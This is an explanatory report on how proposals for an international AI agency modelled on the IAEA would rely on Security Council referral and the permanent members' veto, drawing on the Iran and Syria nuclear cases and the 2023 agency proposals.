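# How Proposals for an International AI Agency Handle Security Council Enforcement

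## How an international agency refers a violation to the Security Council

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation through which states would set limits on the most capable AI systems and check that everyone complies. Researchers, companies, a United Nations (UN) advisory body and groups of governments have proposed versions since 2023. Many use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a starting point, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that they do not contribute to weapons programmes.

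The IAEA can detect a violation but has little power to punish one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines five security agreements for lessons on AI. It describes the IAEA as supplying information to the UN Security Council, which has the authority to impose sanctions or use force. Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto a substantive decision by voting against it. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's arrangement would also depend on those five governments.

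### From the inspectors to the Council

The rules that the IAEA polices come mostly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promise in it not to acquire them, and they accept "safeguards": inspections, records and technical checks by which others can confirm that they keep the promise. The general word for such checking is verification. Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, lays down what follows a breach:

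1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states.
3. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred. If it makes this formal decision, a finding of noncompliance, it calls on the state to put things right at once.
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council. The report to the Council is the Security Council referral.
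5. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may apply the agency's own penalties.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the Statute uses the word "shall" for each report in the chain, which makes the steps legally binding. The Board still has considerable discretion. The Statute does not define noncompliance, as the Association also points out, and the Board is a political body that judges both whether a failure counts and when to report it to the Council. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take the last steps of the reporting process one at a time or all at once.

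A definition would narrow that room, but it might not help. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, thought that a working definition might encourage governments to report violations without regard to their political agendas. He also thought that a strict definition could stop the Board from making a finding in an unusual case, and could show a cheating state exactly how far it may go.

No state has a veto on the Board. The Statute reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology (13 of the 35, by Wasil and colleagues' count), but each governor has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides findings and referrals. Russia and China can therefore be outvoted on the Board on a matter that either could veto in the Security Council.

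The agency's own penalties reflect its role as a supplier, since much of the Statute concerns a body that stores nuclear material and distributes it for approved projects. The Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. It may also recommend that the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges, which requires a two-thirds majority. A state that built its programme without the agency's help loses little from these penalties. It can also leave the agency by written notice, although it remains bound by the project contracts it has signed.

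These powers don't let the agency block a country's trade or force its way into a building. Its strongest request for access is the "special inspection", for cases where ordinary inspections are not enough. According to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, the agency had used it twice by 2011, in Romania in 1992 at the government's own request, and in North Korea in 1993, where the government refused.

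### What the Council can do with a referral

A referral puts a violation before the Council but does not oblige it to act. Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes for any decision that is not procedural, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council does not treat an abstention as a veto. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference work on the Council's practice, records that the Council adopted resolution 2504 in 2020 although four of the five permanent members abstained. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no permanent member can veto them.

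To coerce a state, the Council turns to Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter:

- Article 39 has the Council determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists.
- Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations.
- Article 42 lets it use armed force, including a blockade, if it considers that the measures in Article 41 would be inadequate or have proved so.

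Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so sanctions under Article 41 bind even states that had no part in the vote. The IAEA lacks this power. Such binding actions (Chapter VII measures) always fall under the voting rule in Article 27(3), so any permanent member can block them by voting no.

The same Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only "in decisions under Chapter VI, and under paragraph 3 of Article 52", which cover the peaceful settlement of disputes and the settlement of local disputes through regional organisations. The rule does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force, so a permanent member accused of a violation may veto sanctions against itself. This matters a good deal for AI because the leading countries, the United States and China, are both permanent members.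 Governments have complained that the Council neglects the existing rule. The Procedure of the UN Security Council quotes Australia and Ukraine calling for its application in an October 2014 debate, though applying it fully would not remove the veto over sanctions and force.

### Iran, 2005 and 2006

The referral process worked about as well with Iran as it ever has. On 24 September 2005 the Board adopted the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), which found that Iran's many failures to declare nuclear material and facilities constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C. The vote was 22 to 1, with Venezuela opposed and 12 countries, including Russia and China, abstaining. Although under the Statute the Board "shall" report noncompliance, it did not refer Iran that day and left the timing and content of the report for later.

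The official reason for the delay was to give Iran another chance to negotiate. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) says the Board held back the report for this purpose in September and again in November. The delay also helped win votes. Russia was offering Iran part-ownership of a uranium enrichment plant on Russian soil, and Kerr writes in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that the Americans and Europeans supported Russia's diplomacy largely to win Russia and China over to a referral.

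In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals and announced that it would resume research on the centrifuges that enrich uranium. On 30 January Russia and China reached a compromise with the United States, Britain, France and Germany that the IAEA Board would report Iran to the Security Council, but the Council would wait until after the IAEA's March meeting before deciding on any action. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia and China voted in favour, and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against (IAEA, 2006).

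Verification weakened almost immediately. Iran had been following an additional protocol, an agreement that allows wider inspections, without having ratified it. Kerr reports that Iran stopped doing so the day after the vote and made the agency remove the cameras and seals that Iran's basic safeguards agreement did not require.

The Council's president issued a statement on 29 March, and on 31 July the Council demanded in resolution 1696 that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran did not comply, and on 23 December, nearly eleven months after the referral and fifteen after the finding, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737 under Article 41. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the resolution required every state to stop supplying Iran with items that could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water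 work or missiles for nuclear weapons, and to freeze the assets of listed people and companies. It also set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to monitor the sanctions.

The Council also made the agency's demands legally binding. In September 2005, the Board had described Iran's suspension of enrichment as voluntary and non-binding. Resolution 1696 made the suspension mandatory in July 2006, and resolution 1737 repeated the order in December, with the IAEA to verify the suspension.

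No state vetoed the 2006 resolution, but the possibility of a veto probably shaped its text. Russia's representative described the consultations as long and difficult. He stressed that measures under Article 41 did not permit the use of force, and that cooperation with Iran outside the restricted areas should continue. The resolution exempts equipment and assembled fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. China's representative called the sanctions limited and reversible. The preamble refers to proliferation risks but never expressly declares a threat to the peace, although Article 39 seems to call for such a declaration. Wasil and colleagues link the sanctions to the 2015 nuclear deal, which followed years of negotiation and which the United States left in 2018.

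### Syria, 2011

Syria's case concerned a building at a site called Dair Alzour, which Israel bombed and destroyed in September 2007. In April 2008 the United States briefed the IAEA on its view that Syria had been building a secret reactor there. Inspectors visited that June, after which Syria refused to discuss the site substantively. On 24 May 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

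This time the Board made the finding and the referral at a single meeting, on 9 June 2011. The resolution it adopted, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), finds Syria in noncompliance in paragraph 1 and reports it to the Security Council in paragraph 3. Crail gives the vote as 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. Seventeen was half of the 34 governors present, so the resolution passed only because abstentions do not count. Russia and China voted against it. Brazil, India and South Africa, all members of the Security Council at the time, abstained.

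Eight days after the vote, Hibbs correctly predicted that the Security Council would take no action, because Russia and China had voted no in Vienna, and no sanctions followed. The Council heard an IAEA official behind closed doors on 14 July and took no immediate action, Israel National News reported from a Reuters dispatch. Britain's ambassador called the briefing "devastating" and said the only possible conclusion was that Syria had had a clandestine nuclear plant. Israel National News also reported that Russia and China questioned why the Council should be involved when the plant was gone.

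Hibbs thought that Russia's vote reflected its comfortable relationship with the Syrian regime and its anger at NATO, the Western military alliance, for helping to overthrow the government of Libya. At the time, the Syrian government was violently suppressing protests. Crail reports that European states withdrew a draft Council resolution on the repression after Russia and China threatened to veto it. The record in Security Council Report's *S/PV.6627* shows that the two countries vetoed a separate draft on Syria that year.

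But the nuclear case against Syria was also weaker than Iran's on its merits. Governments that abstained told Crail that "very likely" was too weak a basis for a referral, and one diplomat said that if there had ever been a threat, the Israelis had destroyed it. Just before the July briefing, Security Council Report's *Briefing by the IAEA* (2011) made a similar point about urgency and added that some members wanted to give Syria time to keep a promise to cooperate. Iran's programme, by contrast, was active and growing in 2006. From these two cases alone, it would be hard to tell whether the permanent members' interests or the facts of each case accounted for the difference.

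### Iran again, 2026

A third referral is a closer comparison because it also concerns Iran. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board did not vote to report the finding to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

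On the technical facts, this case is far more serious than the one in 2006, when Iran was feeding uranium gas into a test cascade of ten centrifuges. The IAEA estimates that before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran has not accounted for the material since. In 2011 Hibbs still thought the danger from Iran might win over Russia and China. In 2026 Murphy judged concrete action by the Council unlikely, because Iran's allies hold vetoes.

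Russia and China's conduct since then supports his view. The day after the vote, Russia's envoy said that Moscow would not let anyone reimpose sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Western governments hold that the old UN sanctions have been back in force since 2025, but Russia and China deny it. A week later, the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor those sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour, two more than the Charter requires, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

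Much besides Russian and Chinese policy changed between 2006 and 2026. Iran has been at war with the United States, and China's envoy blamed American strikes and "maximum pressure" for the crisis, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. But the war affects the outcome in the Security Council largely through how Russia and China respond to it, since the American draft otherwise had enough votes to pass. The IAEA's role in the procedure was the same in both years, and its Board's majority was nearly as large in 2026 as in 2006. When the Council met on the new referral in late October, Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

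## Why the veto weighs more on AI than on nuclear safeguards

Iran and Syria have no veto, so their cases turned on whether Russia and China would protect them. An AI agency would have a harder problem, because the two countries that lead in AI can protect themselves. The objection runs as follows:

1. An agency modelled on the IAEA cannot coerce a state, so enforcement ends at the Security Council.
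2. A permanent member can block Council action against itself or a partner.
3. The leading AI developers are in permanent member states.
4. The agency therefore cannot enforce its rules where they matter most.

The premises are broadly true, but each needs some qualification, and the qualifications affect how much an agency could still achieve.

### Where the developers and the chips are

Most companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) have their headquarters in the United States or China. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. France has a smaller company, Mistral AI, and the American-owned Google DeepMind is based in London. No country outside the Security Council's five permanent members seems to have a developer that competes with the American and Chinese leaders.

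The chip supply chain lies largely in places without a Security Council veto, which is one reason several proposals would use chips for leverage. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips used to train AI systems, and it depends on machines from ASML, in the Netherlands. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks this concentration also makes AI easier to monitor than nuclear technology. He points out in a June 2025 essay, *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, that there is only one TSMC and one ASML, but there are nine nuclear powers and perhaps soon ten. If he is right, an AI agency might find violations more easily than the IAEA does and still be less able to punish them.

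The objection about developers' location applies only to training that a permanent member's government orders, wants or tolerates. If a company broke the rules against its government's wishes, the government could stop it under national law, without the Security Council.

Governments' interests may diverge on fewer AI rules than it first appears. Brundage says people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to create, so he sees room for minimum standards, with audits of everyone who has very large amounts of computing power. He also warns that rules negotiated this way might cover only the most egregious risks. Interests diverge most on rules that would make a government give up a lead over its rivals, which are also the rules it would be most tempted to break.

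### The nuclear treaty asks less of the five

The NPT mostly avoids the problem of enforcing rules against permanent members. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that meet this definition are the five permanent members of the Security Council, as Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. The treaty commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but gives the IAEA no role in checking whether they do. Only the other parties have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five admit inspectors to some civilian sites under voluntary agreements.

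A permanent member can therefore build more warheads without breaking a safeguards agreement, so the IAEA's Board has nothing to refer to the Security Council. The countries that the Board has found in noncompliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) had all joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. The veto obstructs nuclear enforcement when a permanent member shields another country. This is a serious weakness, but the Council can still act against many countries.

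An AI treaty could copy both this bargain and the IAEA's procedure. The leading countries would keep their frontier AI, and the agency would inspect everyone else. Referral would then work about as well as it does for nuclear material. But such a treaty would mainly limit the spread of frontier AI to new countries. It would do little about a race between the United States and China, or about an accident in one of their laboratories, and these are among the main reasons people want an agency. To address them, the agency would have to bind the permanent members.

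### Chemical weapons and the Russian case

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer legal precedent because it bans chemical weapons for all its parties, including the Security Council's permanent members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance, has strong inspection powers on paper, including "challenge inspections" at 12 hours' notice. But it relies on the Security Council for serious penalties, much as the IAEA does.

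Akash Wasil, a researcher at the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, examined both organisations for lessons about AI. His *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) discusses Iran, Syria and Russia.

He thinks Iran's first referral to the Security Council shows how much enforcement depends on the preferences of powerful countries. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States badly weakened the deal by leaving it and reimposing its own sanctions. It did not need a veto to do this, because any party that is important enough to an agreement can damage it by leaving.

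The Syrian case, which concerns chemical weapons and not the suspected reactor, follows a familiar pattern in which a permanent member shields a partner. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil writes that the Security Council blocked stricter enforcement and that Russia had pledged its support to Syria.

In Russia's case, the accused country was a permanent member of the Security Council. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed its own sanctions. According to Wasil, the OPCW opened no official investigation. He also writes that Russia lost its seat on the OPCW, presumably meaning its Executive Council, since Russia is still a member of the OPCW. Of the three cases, this one most resembles a violation of an AI treaty by the United States or China. It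 stalled long before anyone could cast a veto, because without an investigation the OPCW had no finding to refer to the Security Council.

Wasil still favours agreements on AI. He argues that inspectors give governments information they could not otherwise trust, and that compliance will vary with politics. He also thinks an AI agreement would not have to last forever, because its purpose would be to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. On that view, an agreement that eventually fails may still have been worth making. But his cases give little reason for confidence that an agreement would last long without enforcement against the leading countries.

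### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Brundage wrote his essay while Israel was bombing Iran. He thinks an IAEA for AI would need access and credibility above all. Access means knowing where the largest data centres are and being able to inspect them and audit the systems inside. Credibility means that nearly everyone accepts the agency as a competent and neutral judge of the facts. He wrote that "bombs are still falling" even though the IAEA arguably had both and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran.

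Brundage's explanation has more to do with interests than with voting rules. Iran seemed at least to be considering whether nuclear weapons would make it more secure, and this made other countries, especially Israel, feel less secure. Inspections cannot settle that kind of conflict. Brundage finds it plausible that the 2015 deal would have prevented the crisis if it had survived, but he concludes that an agency is not enough by itself. His argument would still hold if the veto were abolished, because governments would still have opposed interests.

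The Board's finding against Iran, made the day before the bombing began, fits his account. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) bases the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The agency had concluded that three undeclared sites were part of a structured programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The Board also found that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence, but it put off reporting the case to the Council. When the strikes came, the Council therefore had no referral on which Russia or China could use a veto.

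Enforcement does not always end at the Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but a strong enough state can use force or economic pressure without the Council's approval. Such action may be unlawful. Davenport and Rostampour (2026), writing in the Arms Control Association's journal, call the Israeli and American strikes illegal.

The IAEA also lost much of its access because of the strikes. It withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026), and Iran suspended cooperation. The two sides later agreed on a process for resuming safeguards at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled this agreement in response to a November 2025 Board resolution urging it to implement its safeguards fully.

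A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 10 June the Board adopted the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board regretted that Iran had not corrected its noncompliance over the previous year, but again put off the report to the Security Council, which it did not request until September. The IAEA reported on 13 November that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, and that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

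### How sanctions returned without a vote to impose them

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal contained one way around the veto. Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the deal, included a procedure that diplomats call "snapback". According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old UN sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted.

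A veto ordinarily blocks sanctions. Under snapback, it could only stop the Council from continuing sanctions relief, so a permanent member could use it to restore sanctions but not to prevent them.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September, a draft resolution to continue the relief received 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A draft to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

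Russia and China then obstructed the sanctions in other ways. They hold that the snapback was invalid. The Council's members have not agreed on a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions, so the committee cannot work. Diplomats told The National that China and Russia also rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. Security Council Report (2025) had relayed analysts' warnings that the two might challenge both bodies in this way. The veto of September 2026 stopped the Council from extending the panel's mandate. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions remained binding on every UN member, but their practical effect now depends largely on governments that accept them.

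Under snapback, a permanent member cannot block everything, although it can still weaken the result. Russia and China also had to agree to the procedure in advance, which they did in 2015, when Iran was its only target. For an equivalent to work against the United States or China, that country would have to accept an automatic penalty for its own future violations.

### A prohibited training run in a permanent member

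Suppose an AI treaty copies the IAEA's procedure and forbids training a system with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold. Inspectors at a data centre in a permanent member of the Security Council find that a training run has crossed the threshold with the government's approval.

The inspectors report to the head of the agency, who takes the evidence to its board. The accused government can vote against a finding of noncompliance there, but cannot veto it. It can also pressure governments that depend on its trade or military protection. Many of them might abstain, but abstentions alone would not block the finding, as the IAEA's vote on Syria showed. The board could therefore find the United States or China noncompliant, if the inspectors have gathered enough evidence.

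The board refers the case to the Security Council. The accused government cannot veto the meeting itself, because the decision to hold one is procedural. In March 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to go ahead with a meeting on Iran that Russia and China opposed, the United Nations reports. It adopted the agenda for its October meeting by the same vote, and the IAEA's Director General then briefed it on the missing uranium, according to A News. The head of an AI agency could likewise present the evidence with the accused government in the room.

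Other members then propose a resolution under Chapter VII that orders the government to halt the run and imposes sanctions until it does. Fourteen members vote in favour, but the accused government vetoes it. Russia similarly vetoed a draft in February 2022 that 11 members supported and that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. The Council could instead try a recommendation under Chapter VI, where the accused government would have to abstain if members applied the rule on parties to a dispute. But the other permanent members could still veto the recommendation, and the accused government could ignore it if it passed.

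After a veto, the agency would have only its own penalties, such as suspending the violator's privileges or withdrawing technical help. A country that leads in AI would have little need for that help, and it could leave the agency if it objected to the penalties.

Even without a veto, this procedure would probably be too slow. Iran's first referral took almost eleven months to lead to sanctions, while a large training run may take only a few months. By the time sanctions came, the government would probably have a finished model, which it could copy and hide much more easily than a centrifuge plant. Brundage raises a similar concern about "breakout time", the interval between deciding to build a weapon and having one, which the 2015 deal aimed to keep at around a year for Iran. He thinks some important changes to an AI system could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though he stresses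 that nobody knows yet.

If the data centre were elsewhere, the result would depend on whether a permanent member chose to protect the host country. A permanent member could veto action against a close partner, as Russia and China have done for Syria. If none did, the Council could impose sanctions, as it did on Iran in 2006.

### What a referral can still achieve

Defenders of the IAEA model can accept these points and still think a referral is worthwhile, because a finding has uses outside the Council. When Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, their letter (United Nations, 2025) relied on the IAEA Director General's reports. One report, from November 2019, put Iran's enriched uranium at 372.3 kg, above the deal's limit of 300 kg. The inspectors' measurements helped to restore UN sanctions without a new vote to impose them. Governments can also cite a finding when they impose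 their own sanctions or restrict trade.

A finding about the United States or China might matter most as information for the other. Wasil has recommended the "trust but verify" approach that Ronald Reagan took to nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. Both countries were permanent members of the Council, so neither could expect it to punish the other. But each could stop complying if it caught the other cheating, and the risk of losing the agreement gave both a reason to keep it. An AI agency could support a similar bargain by reporting publicly whether both countries were keeping to the limits. However, the penalty for cheating would be a renewed race, which would endanger countries that had broken no rule.

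Iran's second referral has produced less so far. The American ambassador to the IAEA said the September resolution was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional", as Davenport and Rostampour report. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because he expected Russia and China to block Western pressure at the Council. A finding can also reduce access, as Iran's reaction to the November 2025 resolution suggests. However, the agency had already withdrawn its inspectors because of the bombing, so the Board cannot fairly be blamed for most of the lost inspections.

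A veto also has political drawbacks for the government that casts it. The vote is public and often follows an agency's presentation of its evidence, and since 2022 the General Assembly has normally debated each veto within ten working days. Russia and China seem to have wanted to avoid the September 2026 vote. They strongly urged the United States not to put its draft to a vote, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). When the United States went ahead, its representative accused them of trying to stifle reporting on their own dealings with Iran. Governments that want to avoid a veto may also compromise, as in 2006, when Russia and China accepted sanctions after narrowing them.

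In 2026, though, Russia and China were evidently willing to accept the consequences. Russia had already used a veto in March 2024 to end the UN's expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. A legal objection can reduce the consequences further. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the September referral lacked a legal basis, which allowed them to dispute the procedure without defending Iran's conduct. A government accused of illegal AI training could do the same by disputing how the inspectors had counted the computation. It would also have more at stake than Russia and China had in the Iranian panel of experts, especially if it believed the forbidden system would give it a decisive military or economic advantage.

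Referral is most promising against countries that no permanent member protects. The 2006 sanctions on Iran are the best evidence, since Russia and China had interests there and still voted for them. Protection can change, however, and twenty years later the same two governments were defending Iran. For AI, the number of countries the Council could act against may grow. Few governments outside the permanent members could support a frontier training run today, but a given level of capability tends to become cheaper over time. Brundage expects the ten largest data centres to be fairly easy to track and the top hundred or thousand much harder. Referral could help with countries that reach this capability later, provided they were willing to join an agency whose penalties would rarely apply to the countries ahead of them.

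## The 2023 calls for an IAEA for AI

The idea of an IAEA for AI became popular in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April Marcus and Reuel called for a new global body in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in The Economist. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, raised the idea again at a US Senate hearing in May. He recalls being amazed when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators at the same hearing that he agreed. Later that month Altman and two of his co-founders proposed "something like an IAEA" in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour such an agency.

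Two academic papers then developed the idea in more detail. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies, one of which might inspect data centres. In October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) The legal scholar Chesterman had already proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021).

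None of the 2023 proposals gives the Security Council a role in punishing violations or discusses the veto. They mostly use the IAEA as a model for inspections and leave open what would happen after inspectors found a violation.

| Proposal | Who would find a violation | Who would decide on a response | What a violating state would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman (2021) | The agency | The agency to some extent, but mainly governments | Graduated enforcement |
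| Marcus and Reuel (April 2023) | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| OpenAI (May 2023) | An international authority | The authority, for AI projects | Left open, though projects could face limits on deployment |
| Guterres (June 2023) | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Ho and colleagues (July 2023) | An international organisation, or governments reporting on themselves | Individual governments | Import restrictions, or no access to AI and computing power |
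| Hausenloy and colleagues (October 2023) | Member governments, checking one another | Member governments | Export controls on AI chips |

### A precursor from 2021

Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would police a few "red lines", uses of AI that countries should ban. The main ones were weapons without meaningful human control and systems that nobody could reliably contain. He argued that existing law does little about AI that causes harm across borders. Without a treaty, a government mainly has to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and warn other countries if it happens.

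According to *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, the agency Chesterman proposed would write safety standards, trace whoever was responsible for "rogue" AI and warn governments of emergencies. It would take "a graduated approach to enforcement" and, like the IAEA, could have a Board oversee operations between the yearly meetings of all members. But Chesterman expected enforcement of most AI rules to depend on governments.

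Chesterman called the difficulty of enforcing compliance the "biggest hurdle" for international law. He also doubted that stronger institutions would solve it: "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members." The United States or China can decline to join an agency that might punish it. He hoped to attract members with a bargain like the IAEA's, which offered most countries access to nuclear technology and assured the nuclear powers that they would keep their military advantage for now.

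Chesterman mentions the Council's powers only in passing. He cites action under Chapter VII as the most prominent case of international law applying inside a country without its consent. He describes the veto and recognised status as a nuclear power as among "the most blatant concessions of special privileges based on military might". In 2021 he saw no direct equivalent in AI, but he thought smallpox offered a precedent. After its eradication, countries destroyed all known stocks of the virus except those in the United States and Russia. The official reason was that these two countries had the most secure laboratories, and the unofficial one was Cold War politics. An AI agency that followed this precedent would exempt the leading countries from some of its rules, much as the NPT does.

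### Inspections without a stated penalty

Marcus and Reuel wanted a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with support from governments, companies and the public. It would bring experts together and develop technical tools, for example to measure how much misinformation AI produces. They mentioned two models for its powers and did not choose between them. One was the IAEA, "with inspection rights". The other was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which they called a softer model because its members make their own laws and take advice from the agency. They mentioned penalties only once, suggesting that the agency could consider how to penalise people who spread misinformation on a large scale. In April 2023 they had not yet settled on any rules for governments, and they had no procedure for dealing with governments that break them.

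OpenAI's founders made a more specific proposal for superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than AGI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely developers deploy their systems. The founders thought tracking computing power and energy use could help make the idea practical.

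These powers apply to AI projects, not to governments that break the rules. A limit on deployment is a serious penalty for a company that sells access to its models, if its government enforces the limit. If that government is paying for the project, or has told the company to turn inspectors away, the authority can do nothing more. The founders also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year, with the "backing power" of a new organisation, but did not explain what that power would be.

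The founders called their short post initial thinking, so it would be unfair to expect a full legal design from it. They expected companies to adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries to follow, before any agency existed. But one of their own arguments makes the gap look more serious. They wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. An agency that only sets conditions on training would need less surveillance, but would face much the same difficulty with a government determined to ignore it.

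Guterres's endorsement added political weight to the idea but no detail. TRT World reported that he found the IAEA model "very interesting" and announced plans for an advisory body on AI governance. His main qualification about the agency was that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He did not address violations in his reported remarks. A Secretary-General could hardly have promised much about them, because an agency has only the powers that governments give it.

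### Penalties through trade

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* had eleven authors, including researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the four bodies it describes, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues describe several levels of monitoring. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could review each country's regulations, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. The most intrusive option would be to find and inspect large data centres, partly modelled on IAEA safeguards. Ho and colleagues warn that governments would find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

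Ho and colleagues come closest to proposing a penalty when they discuss how to persuade countries to take part. Access to AI technology or computing power could depend on participation. Governments "might also adopt import restrictions on AI from countries that are not certified" by the organisation, much as they close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. Each government would decide this for itself, without a Security Council vote, so the restrictions would bypass the veto, though Ho and colleagues don't present them as a way to do so. Robert Trager, a co-author, and others also proposed a scheme in which countries would restrict trade with states whose AI regulation had not earned certification.

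These measures would put the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign AI and foreign computing power. The United States has less reason to fear losing access to systems that its own companies make. Other countries could still hurt those companies by restricting imports, but they would have to give up some of the best AI systems. More broadly, Ho and colleagues think it would be highly difficult to set up adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides, although they add that the major powers may share an interest in safety. They also expect some governments to stay out of any agreement that resembles arms control, for fear that rivals would secretly cheat or use inspections to learn state secrets.

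The MAGIC proposal deals more directly than the other 2023 texts with a member government that breaks its commitments. Under the proposal, only MAGIC could train AI above a compute threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member governments would require cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs everywhere else, and would be "responsible for ensuring mutual verification". They would also place export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment, both for countries outside the agreement and for "non-compliant signatory countries".

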